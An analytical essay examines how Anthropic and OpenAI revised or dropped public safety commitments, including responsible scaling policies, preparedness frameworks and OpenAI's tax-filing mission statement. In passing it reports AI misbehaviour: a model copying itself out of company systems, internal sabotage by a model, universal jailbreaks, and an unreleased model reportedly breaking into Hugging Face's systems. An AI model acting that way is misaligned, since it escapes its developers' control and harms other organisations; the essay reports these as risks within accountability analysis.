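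When a company takes down the text of a commitment but leaves up a description of its practices, it becomes harder to hold the company to them, because describing current work is weaker than promising to continue it. Anthropic committed to red-teaming in the White House document, but the hub introduced red-teaming as an example of what the company might do. If Anthropic stopped, a reader who had only the hub could complain that the page was out of date but would have trouble showing that the company had broken its word.

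The descriptions also changed between copies. In the older copy, Anthropic wrote that it published a model card or addendum "with each new model release", but further down it wrote that it did so only with each new model family. By August it had changed the first passage to the narrower wording and deleted the later sentence. A family can include several models, and the White House commitment covers every significant new public release within its scope, so Anthropic promised less in the August wording than it had in 2023.

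Anthropic did more than its wording required. That same month, it released Claude Opus 4.1, an update within an existing family, and published an addendum on the model's safety testing. Anthropic may have narrowed the sentence only to remove a contradiction.

The older copy included "nation-states" among the groups whose methods Anthropic considered when reviewing threats to its security, but the August copy referred only to "sophisticated threat actors". The new phrase could easily include governments, and neither copy shows whether the company had changed its defences.

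The hub's statement on personal data is a clearer case, because Anthropic's practice changed along with the wording. In the older copy, Anthropic wrote that by default it did not train its models on users' prompts or Claude's answers. By July 2026, it wrote that customers could opt out of training. Anthropic had announced this change for consumer accounts in August 2025 and asked existing users to choose, so it was not silent. But the change directly affected users' privacy, and readers of the current sentence would not learn that the default was once the opposite.

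### A retreat or a reorganisation?

Critics had good reason to suspect a political motive. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, and three days later he signed an order calling for AI "free from ideological bias". Five weeks after that, Anthropic, which needed the new administration's goodwill, had removed the Biden-era commitments, including one to research discrimination. People of Color in Tech noted that other technology companies were deleting language about diversity at the time.

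Anthropic's explanation is also plausible. It was combining pledges that overlapped heavily, and the G7 code covers largely the same topics as the older White House document, including security testing, information sharing, labelling AI-generated content and research on societal risks. Someone preparing the new page could have decided that a separate reference to the White House document was unnecessary.

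The G7 code had another practical advantage over the White House list: it came with a voluntary reporting scheme that set questions for companies to answer. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published on 15 April, answers a question about how the company classifies risks by referring readers to the hub. The White House commitments had no questionnaire, which would explain why Anthropic built its labels around the G7 code and never did the same for the White House commitments. Because the report relies on the hub, Anthropic can also change part of its answer to the G7 by editing its own website, without changing the date on the report.

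Anthropic kept the pledge on sexual images, which also came from Biden's White House. This is some evidence against a political purge, but not strong evidence, because preventing such images had support in both parties. Melania Trump went to Congress on 3 March to promote a bill on the subject. A company that wanted to please the new administration could have kept that pledge and dropped the one about discrimination.

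The labels could explain why one pledge vanished and the other stayed, without Anthropic having made any decision about discrimination research or the new president. In both 2025 copies, a label cites the pledge on sexual images, but the July 2023 commitments appear only in the list at the bottom. If the redesigned page went live without that list, the pledge on sexual images would still have been visible and the 2023 commitments would have disappeared entirely, which is what The Midas Project reported. The plain-text copy from July 2026 shows the same result. This explanation depends on the labels already having had that form in February 2025, and nobody at Anthropic has confirmed it.

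A broken link is a less convincing explanation for the removal, because the September 2024 pledge's link had also stopped working and that pledge stayed on the list. The Trump administration replaced the White House website on the day it took office, and the National Archives now hosts the text of the 2023 commitments. Anthropic's list linked to the original documents, so a web designer might have removed the entry because its link no longer worked.

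Anthropic's conduct that winter does not suggest that it was backing away from the commitments. On 24 February, in the week of the deletion, it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a long report on the model's testing, including results on a standard test of social bias. On 6 March, in its recommendations for the Trump administration's AI plan, it asked the government to keep and strengthen its ability to test AI models for national security risks. It would have had little reason to ask for that if it were trying to distance itself from Biden's AI policy. But the two documents provide little evidence about its promises on weight security or information sharing, because most of that work is private.

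The company's quick reaffirmation is also weak evidence. A company that had removed the commitments carelessly would have reaffirmed them once someone noticed, and so would a company that had hoped nobody would. The later copies are more informative because Anthropic prepared them after the news coverage had ended. By August 2025 it listed the White House commitments, still under their original name, although it could have left them out with little risk of a second news story. In July, Trump had signed another order, this one against what he called "woke AI" in government. Anthropic later added "political evenhandedness" to the research subjects on its hub but kept discriminatory outputs there too.

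A reorganisation, probably a careless one, is the better explanation on this evidence. Anthropic may still have been less careful with the list than it would have been in 2024, because the list had lost its political sponsor. Nothing on the page could rule that out. A copy from the days around 27 February could only help show whether the other pledges had also been missing from the list for a time.

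Clark's claim that there had been no change in substance is right about the commitments themselves, but it answers the concern about transparency less well. Anthropic had built the page so that outsiders could follow its promises, and for at least some days one of the most important was missing from it. The company told nobody until The Midas Project asked in public. Whatever the reason for it, this was a silent edit, and Anthropic only partly repaired it.

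By July 2026, Anthropic could have better justified dropping the commitments by arguing that regulations now covered substantially the same issues, though probably not all eight promises. California's SB 53, in effect since January, required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. On watermarking, Anthropic wrote on its hub that it was preparing to comply with applicable laws by their deadlines. If it did remove the commitments from the list at that stage, a sentence citing the new regulations as the reason would have been enough to announce the removal.

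### The other signatories

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google each published a blog post about the commitments on 21 July 2023, the day the White House announced them, and OpenAI reproduced them in full. Companies rarely revise old posts, and a redesign is less likely to remove a dated post than an entry on a regularly updated page. No comparable deletion seems to have come to light at the six original signatories other than Anthropic.

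Signatories that avoided this criticism were not necessarily more faithful to the commitments. Anthropic was open to it partly because it had published a running list of its promises, which gave a watchdog something to compare. A signatory that never published such a list had nothing to delete, and outsiders had to ask about its progress.

Emails published by the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, show a researcher's attempt to get a statement from Amazon for a report on the voluntary commitments. The researcher wrote on 18 December 2024 and asked for the statement before 16 January. An Amazon manager covering for a colleague on leave later replied that several staff had been unexpectedly absent and that she was still waiting for information. She promised a response by the following Tuesday.

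## Safety-framework changes missing from the developers' own summaries, October 2024 to May 2025

Unlike Anthropic's transparency hub, safety frameworks usually come with a list of changes, and most readers rely on it. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has 18 numbered pages and the version it replaced had at least 22, and few people will compare the two when the company has supplied a two-page list. A change missing from the list is in effect silent for readers who trust it, even though the new text is public.

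A diff is little help when a company rewrites a policy thoroughly, as OpenAI did when it dropped its ban on military use. Readers then depend more on the company's own account of the changes.

Between October 2024 and May 2025, critics accused Anthropic twice and OpenAI once of quietly weakening a safety framework. The charge that the developer left the change out of its own summary fits OpenAI's revision best. It is partly right about Anthropic's first revision and mostly wrong about the second, which Anthropic listed but understated.

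### Testing whether a change is substantive

A rewrite alters hundreds of sentences, mostly harmlessly, and nobody expects a company to list every change. One workable test for which changes to list is whether some action would break the old text but comply with the new one, or the reverse. If so, the change is substantive and should be listed.

To apply the test, a reader restates the old promise as a duty (who must do what, and by when), finds any new text on the same subject, and checks specific actions against both. For example, Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy to test for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) changed the three months to six. A five-month gap between tests would have broken the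 old rule but not the new one, so the change is substantive. Anthropic listed the change with both figures and said the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often when they could have been improving the tests.

The wording of the new rule was looser than that entry suggests. Zach Stein-Perlman, who reviews AI companies' safety policies, noticed in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) that Anthropic would only "routinely" check whether a full assessment was due. If it checked after 5.5 months and again two months later, the full assessment would start at 7.5 months. With a check every $k$ months, the gap can approach $6 + k$ months. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy already meant six months. Stein-Perlman accepted that this was the intention but objected that the wording allowed a longer gap.

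He also referred to the "LeCun test", named after Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic about catastrophic risk from AI. A policy passes if it would still work at a company whose leaders didn't believe in the danger. Readers can also compare two versions of a policy by asking how little a reluctant company could do and still comply with each.

Sometimes neither the old nor the new version of a framework is clear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of OpenAI's 2025 revision, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse. Replacing a clear requirement with a vague one is a substantive change because it gives the company a choice it didn't have before. If both versions were vague, a complaint that the company's summary omitted the change is weak.

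The test catches improvements as well as retreats, and it doesn't measure how important a change is or whether the developer described a listed change fairly. In October 2024, Anthropic removed a commitment to protect its existing models against distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copycat model on the original's answers. It disclosed this under a heading that began "Clarified". That word played down the removal, but anyone who read the entry would have found out about it, so this is a lesser fault than leaving the change out.

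### Anthropic's promise to define the next level first

Anthropic's policy sorts its precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). When the company published the first version in September 2023, its models were at ASL-2, ASL-3 was next, and it had not yet worked out ASL-4. *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* compares this to "building the airplane while flying it". To keep the work from slipping indefinitely, the company committed to define each level by the time it reached the one below. Before training ASL-3 models, for example, it would define the capabilities that made a model ASL-4 and the "warning sign evaluations" that would show a model was getting close.

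When a company sets its next safety threshold matters, because once it has a powerful new model ready to sell, it has a strong interest in where that threshold falls. It can set the threshold more honestly before it knows whether its model crosses it.

In the October 2024 version, Anthropic promised to add the ASL-4 thresholds in a later update but set no date. It also promised to test any model that needed ASL-3 safeguards against the "forthcoming" thresholds before deploying it, so the thresholds had to exist before release. It was no longer clear whether they had to exist before training. One passage required this test for both training and deploying such models, but a footnote treated ASL-3 security alone as enough to continue training. Under the footnote, Anthropic could keep training an ASL-3 model while ASL-4 was still undefined, which the 2023 text had ruled out.

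| | Anthropic's policy, version 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Old duty | Define ASL-4 capabilities and warning-sign evaluations before training ASL-3 models |
| New duty | Add ASL-4 thresholds at some later date, and test ASL-3 models against them before deployment |
| Summary's wording | No entry on this promise; the introduction describes "a more flexible and nuanced approach" |
| Who noticed | A freelance journalist, in May 2025 |
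| Reply | The 2023 policy is "outdated", and the current one has ASL-4 thresholds |

The changelog in that version has eleven entries. The omission is awkward because Anthropic had promised in 2023 that any updates to the policy would "be noted", and in the new version it promised to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log". Yet in the same document it introduced the changelog as a description of "the most notable changes", which doesn't meet the promise to record any differences.

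Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* would not have alerted readers either. In it, the company wrote that "As before, we maintain our core commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. That was true, but readers could not tell from it whether Anthropic had changed its other commitments.

Stein-Perlman also missed the change to the promise about ASL-4, although he went through the new version within days and listed several ways in which it was weaker. He noticed, for instance, that the old policy had covered "containment", which includes stopping a model from copying itself out of the company's systems, while the new one covered only security against theft. Anthropic's changelog doesn't mention the containment change.

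Anthropic did disclose that it had dropped the promise, 167 days later. It wrote in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), effective from 31 March, that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment" to define evaluations for the next level by the time it developed models at the current one. It explained that dangerous capabilities don't come in neat levels, so the old approach would add needless complexity. It said it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

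This wording implies that the promise was in force until March 2025. If so, the October changelog left out only a looser deadline. But when the journalist Garrison Lovely asked about the promise in May for *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a spokesperson pointed him to the October revision as the one that had changed how the levels worked. On that account, the October changelog left out the end of the promise itself. Anthropic's explanations therefore imply different dates for when it dropped the promise, and a changelog should make that date clear.

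The March disclosure was also easy to miss because it was near the back of a PDF and not in the shorter version history on Anthropic's website. Lovely's article appeared on 22 May 2025, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

Whether Anthropic broke its original promise is less clear than the headline suggests. After the article came out, the company told Lovely that its current policy set thresholds for ASL-4. It had added them in version 2.1, 52 days before releasing Claude Opus 4. One threshold concerns substantial help to a moderately resourced state's weapons programme, and another concerns a dramatic acceleration of AI research. Anthropic announced it had ruled out a need for ASL-4 safeguards in Claude Opus 4. Lovely replied that the 2023 promise had also covered warning-sign evaluations, which the policy still lacked. The company had not yet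 specified the ASL-4 safeguards either.

Another possible defence is that Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. A comment on the same article asked whether this meant the company had not technically broken its word. The argument is weak, because by the time of the release, Anthropic's own rule was to treat a model as having crossed a threshold whenever the company couldn't show otherwise. It would be odd for the uncertainty to trigger the safeguards but not the promise that went with them.

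The spokesperson also rejected Lovely's suggestion that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. This process limits what Anthropic can change, but it doesn't ensure that the public learns about the changes.

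### OpenAI's tests of fine-tuned models

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under it, the company would score each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's autonomy. According to a summary from the time, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, the company would test models at least every time effective training compute doubled, and would first fine-tune them for dangerous capabilities. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrow set of examples. For example, a tester might train a model on virology data to find out how much it could help someone determined to misuse it.

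Fine-tuning a model before testing it could affect what OpenAI was allowed to do with it. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could deploy only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and could develop further only those that scored high or below. A model that hasn't been fine-tuned may score lower than one that has, so a company could keep a model within these limits by skipping the step, without changing the limits themselves.

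On 15 April 2025 OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the new version as having a sharper focus, stronger requirements and "clearer operational guidance". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that the new version no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, and that OpenAI had left this off its list of changes. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote on X, as Fortune reported the next day.

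OpenAI had narrowed the duty. Under the new text, testers should match their methods to the access outsiders will have, for example by fine-tuning a model if OpenAI is going to release its weights. At the time, OpenAI offered its leading models only through its own services, so the example did not apply to them.

| | OpenAI's framework, version 2 |
|---|---|
| Old duty | Fine-tune models for dangerous capabilities and test the results |
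| New duty | Match the testing to outsiders' expected access, for example by fine-tuning if the weights will be public |
| Summary's wording | "clearer operational guidance" on evaluation, with no entry on fine-tuning, according to Adler |
| Who noticed | Steven Adler, within about a day |
| Reply | Apparently none on this point |

Releasing a powerful new model in ChatGPT after testing only its ordinary version would have broken OpenAI's 2023 framework but complies with the 2025 one. This change is clearly substantive and, unlike Anthropic's, doesn't depend on how one reads a footnote.

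Another rewritten duty is harder to judge. OpenAI's old *Preparedness Framework* required it to stop developing a model that still scored critical after safeguards. The revised version requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development once a model reaches the critical level. The new wording might give a reluctant company more leeway, but the old score also depended on OpenAI's opinion of its own safeguards. A critic would have trouble finding an action that one version clearly allows and the other clearly forbids.

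OpenAI did announce other changes that were more likely to make news. It said it would no longer track persuasion under the framework and might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Adler himself was "overall happy" with the update, which he thought had probably taken a lot of work and which OpenAI was not strictly required to publish.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have answered Adler about fine-tuning. That week a spokesperson was asked about a Financial Times report that the company had cut its testing time from months to days. The spokesperson pointed to the new framework and said OpenAI's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous", but didn't address fine-tuning.

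The Financial Times had also reported that OpenAI had done this kind of fine-tuning only in a limited way, on an older and less capable model. OpenAI told the newspaper that there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning and that its methods were the best it could manage. If the report is right, the company was already falling short of the 2023 text, and the revision lowered the promise to match what it was doing. In that case, listing the change would have given readers reason to ask whether OpenAI had ever kept the promise for its newest models.

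OpenAI acted consistently with the new text when it fine-tuned the larger of its open-weight models for biology and hacking before releasing them in August 2025, and published the results. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework again, after it concluded that one unreleased model might have reached a critical level in cybersecurity and that another had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

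### Anthropic's narrower rule on insiders

Anthropic changed its policy again on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, this time by editing a footnote. The ASL-3 security standard requires the company to be highly protected against most attackers who might try to steal a model's weights, including criminal groups, corporate spies and its own employees. The footnote specifies which employees the standard covers.

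| | Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 |
|---|---|
| Old duty | Mitigate "most insider risk", except from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" |
| New duty | Mitigate "basic insider risk", from people without access to systems that process model weights |
| Summary's wording | The update excludes "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" |
| Who noticed | A researcher outside the company, nine days later |
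| Reply | Reasons in the changelog, but apparently none for the timing |

Anthropic disclosed this change. It is the only one listed for the version, and Anthropic quoted the old exclusion and gave its reasons. The researcher who complained that Anthropic had "quietly" weakened the standard also praised the company for keeping a page where people could see the difference.

A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines a "sophisticated" insider as anyone who has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The definition depends on access rather than skill, so it includes a junior engineer with a routine permission, while an expert hacker in the finance department counts as a basic insider. The changelog omits this definition. Most readers would take "sophisticated" to mean a skilled spy, so someone who read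 only the changelog entry would probably have pictured a much smaller group.

Excluding state-compromised insiders changed less than it appears to, because the main text had already excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and listed "insider compromise" as one example. The important change concerns ordinary employees who might steal a model for money or out of a grievance. If every engineer with standing access could copy the weights without anyone stopping them, Anthropic could hardly have claimed under the old wording that it had dealt with most insider risk, but this gap wouldn't count against it under the new wording.

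How much this matters depends on how many people have such access, which Anthropic did not disclose. Its changelog referred to a "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of theft. Critics thought the group could include a large share of the technical staff, since the policy doesn't explain what it means for a system to "process" weights. They also pointed out that outside criminals, whom the standard still covers, often get in by taking over an employee's account. If Anthropic doesn't guard against what that employee could do, its protection against the criminals may be weaker too.

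Anthropic argued that the dangers for which it designed ASL-3 don't depend much on stolen weights. In its view, a model that helps amateurs make biological weapons is most dangerous when many people can use it without safeguards, and this was less likely to result from theft than from a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats all the safeguards. With a model that can do a junior researcher's work, the company worried mainly about internal sabotage by the model itself. The critics replied that somebody could steal a model for its commercial value and the copy could then spread widely. They added that ASL-3 security has to suffice until models reach the next thresholds, by which time they would be far more capable.

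The timing of the change is harder to defend. Anthropic must have ASL-3 safeguards, or equally good temporary measures, once it can't rule out that a model needs them. It changed the standard eight days before first releasing such a model, which raises the suspicion that its controls met the new wording but not the old. If so, it may have been out of compliance before 14 May. Nobody has shown this. Anthropic could have been relying on temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up, or it could have examined insider threats closely only when it had to certify a real model.

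A late change may be justified, since a company learns more about a risk as it gets closer and may honestly conclude that its original standard was too strict. But companies publish policies partly so that outsiders can object before it matters, and eight days leaves little time for that. Anthropic had promised only to publish changes before they took effect. A fixed period for public comment would be a modest addition to that promise.

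### Oversight, a judgement that the change was minor, or concealment

Only people inside the companies know why a change is missing from a summary. An accidental omission is quite plausible for Anthropic's October 2024 version, because the company had changed what "ASL" meant. The term had covered both models and safeguards but now covered only safeguards, so the old promise to "define ASL-4" had no exact counterpart in the new scheme. Lists of changes are also prone to miss deletions, because someone who writes one by going through the new document section by section will find every addition but won't come across the promises that were removed.

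Anthropic may just as plausibly have judged the change minor. It described its list as a selection, so someone chose what to include, and the spokesperson's word "outdated" suggests that the company no longer thought the old promise mattered much. Staff may also have seen the policy as their current best plan, and so felt less need to flag a dropped item than readers who took the word "commit" literally would have. An Anthropic employee who led the work on version 3.0 later conceded, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that.

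The evidence for concealment is weaker. In October 2024 Anthropic listed several changes that critics could easily attack. It doubled the interval between tests, dropped a planned safety margin from its evaluations, and decided that a model able to replicate itself autonomously would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards. OpenAI was similarly open about its changes on persuasion. A company trying to hide its retreats would hardly have chosen to omit the least newsworthy ones. However, both omitted changes eased a duty that was about to become inconvenient. Anthropic was seven months from its first ASL-3 release, and OpenAI was reportedly not doing all the fine-tuning it had promised.

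An outsider could look for a pattern by listing every substantive change in a revision and checking whether the missing ones are mostly retreats. This takes more data than it might seem. Imagine a revision with 20 substantive changes, 12 of which weaken the policy and 8 of which strengthen it, and a list that leaves out 4. If the omissions were random, the chance that all 4 would be weakenings is

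$$\frac{\binom{12}{4}}{\binom{20}{4}} = \frac{495}{4845} \approx 0.10$$

Even a completely one-sided set of omissions would therefore happen by chance about one time in ten. People have found too few omissions in these revisions to support any such conclusion, particularly since critics look harder for retreats than for improvements.

Internal documents would be far more informative. Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the policy, so somebody must have told the directors what was changing. If their briefing included the promise about ASL-4 and the public list did not, the omission was deliberate. If both left it out, the omission was probably an oversight. A draft of the public list with the entry struck out would suggest concealment, unless the editor was cutting for length, and a comment in the margin could show the reason. At OpenAI, the useful record would be the date of the last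 dangerous-capability test on a fine-tuned version of a leading model. If that test was well before April 2025, OpenAI stopped keeping the promise before it changed the text.

A company's response after noticing an omission also helps show why it happened, because adding a line to a changelog takes little effort. Anthropic recorded the end of its promise in March 2025, about two months before Lovely's article and without any known public pressure. This makes oversight or a change of mind more likely than concealment. By contrast, OpenAI does not appear to have added an entry about fine-tuning after Adler's complaint.

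Anthropic listed its change to the insider rule, so that change needs different evidence. Before deploying a model under ASL-3, the company must compile a report on how its safeguards meet the standard. A draft from before 14 May would show whether Anthropic's controls met the old wording.

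## The mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings, 2016 to 2026

Developers usually provide a list of changes when they revise their safety frameworks, though the list may have gaps. OpenAI's tax returns include no such list, but the old returns stay on the public record, so anyone can compare the mission statements in them. In the return covering 2024, OpenAI cut the statement from 63 words to 13, and "safely" was among the words it removed.

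### What the mission line on Form 990 is worth

OpenAI applied to the IRS in 2016 for recognition as a tax-exempt charity, according to Mon Valley Independent's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* (2024). An exempt charity must file a public return every year, usually Form 990. *Openai Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit returns, notes that an organisation may file a shorter form if it has less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets.

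On the first page of its tax return, an organisation may describe either its mission or its most significant activities, but on the second page it must describe its mission. That description sits directly above an account of the organisation's programmes and their costs, so a reader can compare the two. The IRS instructs organisations to give the mission as adopted by their governing body. An officer signs the return under penalties of perjury, and at OpenAI that officer was Sam Altman.

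Willison (2026) writes in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the mission line "has actual legal weight to it" because the IRS can use it to judge whether a charity still deserves its exemption. That weight is limited, since the exemption depends mainly on the purposes in a charity's founding documents and on what the charity does. The mission line is therefore evidence, not a binding rule. The threat of perjury adds little, because a statement of what an organisation hopes to achieve is hard to prove false.

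The line is more useful as a record, because OpenAI doesn't control the public copies of its returns. Federal law requires charities to let the public inspect their returns, and the IRS releases copies that ProPublica and others republish. OpenAI also had to file its return with California and Delaware, and a California copy of the return for 2020 is online. An amended return would only add a second document, which ProPublica warns may not appear in its database.

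Most people never see the old versions, though. Charity Navigator's *Openai Inc*, a page for prospective donors, gives only the latest wording.

### Six wordings in nine returns

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, extracted the mission statement from each return for 2016 to 2024. He loaded the texts into Git, a tool programmers use to track changes to files, so that each edit would be visible. He says he invented the dates in the Git history to put the versions in order, so they don't show when OpenAI changed the statement.

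His text matches the mission statements in OpenAI's tax returns for 2020, 2023 and 2024. For the other years, Gioino, who went through the filings for Fortune, agrees with him on when each phrase was added and removed.

| Phrase | Returns that contain it |
|---|---|
| building AI "as part of a larger community" and wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities" | 2016–2017 |
| benefit humanity "as a whole" | 2016–2019 |
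| "help the world build safe AI technology" | 2016–2020 |
| "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | 2021–2023 |
| "safely benefits humanity" | 2022–2023 |
| "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | 2016–2023 |
| benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" | 2016–2023 |
| "benefits all of humanity" | 2024 |

These returns contain six different wordings, so OpenAI changed the statement five times. Gioino's headline figure of six changes seems to count the original wording as a change.

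OpenAI removed the promise of openness first, in its return for 2018. It had given a reason in April 2018 in its Charter, a public statement of its principles, where it wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. In February 2019 it withheld the full GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse. The deletion matches a change in conduct that OpenAI had explained in public, although not in the return.

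OpenAI rewrote most of the statement for 2021. Its mission changed from advancing "digital intelligence" in the way "most likely to benefit humanity" to building general-purpose AI that "benefits humanity", without the words "most likely". OpenAI had also offered to help the world build safe technology, and it now made this its own goal instead. This was arguably a firmer promise, since it was now clear who had to keep it. In the return for 2022, OpenAI added "safely" and made no other significant change to the wording.

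In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, in which Microsoft invested $1 billion in exchange for a share of future profits, capped at 100 times its investment. OpenAI still described itself as unconstrained by a need for financial return in five more filings. It could have argued that the charity itself had no shareholders and that the cap limited investors' claims. But Microsoft had put in more than $13 billion by 2024, and a company that depends on that much money is constrained by what investors expect. Because a phrase can stay in tax filings for years after it stops being accurate, both its presence and its removal are weak evidence of how a company behaves.

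### Whether "safely" was in every earlier return

Gioino wrote that OpenAI had removed the word "safely", which she described as "found in every IRS filing previously". But in her own year-by-year texts, the word appears in only two of the eight earlier returns, those for 2022 and 2023.

It would have been correct to say that OpenAI removed a reference to "safe AI technology", which appeared in all eight earlier statements but not in the 2024 one. The focus on "safely" has drawn attention to a word OpenAI had used in only two filings and away from this older reference. The 2024 statement also dropped the goal of spreading the benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible. That change attracted much less comment, perhaps because "all of humanity" sounds like a replacement. It is a weaker goal, since a technology can benefit everyone and still benefit some people far more than others.

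Gioino also wrote, incorrectly, that OpenAI had removed all references to safety from the form. In its account of the year's programmes, on the same page as the new mission statement, OpenAI wrote of the importance of building "general-purpose artificial intelligence that safely benefits humanity", which is almost word for word the mission it had just replaced. Anyone trying to remove safety language from the form would surely have noticed this passage.

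### How Ebrahim found the change, and what he made of it

Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed the missing word while reviewing the return, which became public in November 2025. He observes that the deletion had gone largely unreported outside specialist outlets (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). His article was circulating by mid-February 2026, about three months after Altman signed the return, and Fortune's article followed on 23 February.

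Ebrahim thinks the changes "explicitly signal" that OpenAI now ranks profits above the safety of its products. He points out that the changes coincided with OpenAI's restructuring, and that the company was facing several lawsuits over alleged psychological manipulation and wrongful death. He also cites a report by the technology newsletter Platformer that OpenAI had disbanded its "mission alignment" team. Gioino presented the changes in much the same way.

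The timing of the change is weak evidence of the reason for it. Altman signed the return for 2023 on 13 November 2024 and the return for 2024 on 17 November 2025. The wording could have changed at any point in the 369 days between, so almost anything OpenAI did in that year would coincide with the change. The second date was also the last day on which a charity with the usual extension could file, which is enough to explain it. The return covers 2024, but OpenAI completed it 20 days after the restructuring of 28 October 2025 and used its new name, the OpenAI Foundation.

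Ebrahim's case is stronger on the phrase about financial return. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would have become debt if it had not converted to a more conventional company, and the conversion let investors hold ordinary shares with no cap on profits. OpenAI could hardly have kept claiming to be unconstrained by a need for financial return. But deleting the phrase made the tax filing more accurate, and it doesn't explain why OpenAI also deleted "safely".

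His argument also relies on a doubtful claim about control. Because the foundation holds about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group, Ebrahim and Gioino both infer that it gave up nearly three-quarters of its control. But the foundation's control isn't proportional to its shares. Ebrahim himself notes that it appoints every member of the company's board, and WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported that the deal left the nonprofit's board in charge. The nonprofit's board has the power to act against investors' wishes, though it is unclear whether it will.

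### The same sentence in the 2018 Charter

The mission in OpenAI's 2024 return was already in its 2018 Charter, which says the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", without the word "safely". OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which sets the charity's legal purpose, also used that phrase before the restructuring. The simplest explanation for the edit is that somebody replaced an out-of-date paragraph with the sentence OpenAI used everywhere else.

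The IRS asks on the return whether a charity has made significant changes to its governing documents, and the instructions give a change of mission as an example. OpenAI answered yes but listed only its change of name. If that answer is complete, the charity's legal purpose stayed the same, and OpenAI changed only how it described that purpose on the form.

The explanation is weak in two ways. For six years after publishing the Charter, OpenAI used different wording in its returns, and in the return for 2022 it moved further from the Charter by adding "safely". It evidently saw little need for the texts to match until it restructured, when lawyers would have been reviewing all its documents.

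The Charter also contains promises that the tax return lacks. In the sentence after the mission statement, OpenAI says it will try to "directly build safe and beneficial AGI", and further on it commits to research on making AGI safe and to helping a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI first. The Charter therefore makes clear that safety is part of the mission, which readers of the tax return have to infer from the word "benefits".

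OpenAI could have wanted both to tidy up the statement and to play down safety. But a company that wanted to stop promising safety would have had more reason to start with the Charter, which is far better known than its tax returns and contains more specific promises.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI does not seem to have answered Ebrahim. Gioino quotes the company as saying that it reworded its mission as the short sentence and meant to pursue it mainly by trying to make AGI safe and sharing the benefits. OpenAI added that its aim of benefiting humanity had not changed.

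OpenAI published the passage in December 2024, almost a year before it filed the shorter statement, so it isn't a reply about the tax return. The passage comes from a post arguing for a new corporate structure and describes what OpenAI did in 2019, when it set up the for-profit subsidiary. It supports the idea that the company had long regarded the short sentence as its real mission, but it doesn't explain why the returns kept a different one until 2025, or why OpenAI left out the part about safe AGI when it copied the sentence into the return.

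### What the attorneys general require

OpenAI needed the agreement of the attorneys general of California and Delaware to restructure, because states supervise charities and their assets. It signed a memorandum of understanding with California in October 2025, and Delaware endorsed it, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*. Ebrahim picks out three conditions that bear on safety:

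- A safety and security committee of the foundation's board can require measures that may include halting the release of a product.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not financial interests.
- The foundation appoints all the company's directors.

The second condition makes the wording of the mission more important than it used to be. Suppose the directors have to decide whether to release a chatbot that helps most users but makes a small number of vulnerable people worse off. If the mission were AI that "safely benefits humanity", a director who objected could cite the word "safely". Under the shorter mission, that director would have to argue that a product that harms some people does not benefit *all* of humanity, and a colleague could reply that no technology passes that test. The wording would matter much less for a model that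 might help someone start a pandemic, since nobody could call that a benefit.

Ebrahim concludes that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when neither organisation's mission mentions it. He adds that all but one of the directors sit on both boards, so they would largely be overseeing themselves. The overlap is a serious problem, but he makes too much of the missing word. The committee's power to stop a release doesn't depend on how OpenAI phrases its mission, and the old mission statement never gave anyone that power. The memorandum is a much firmer commitment than one word in a tax filing.

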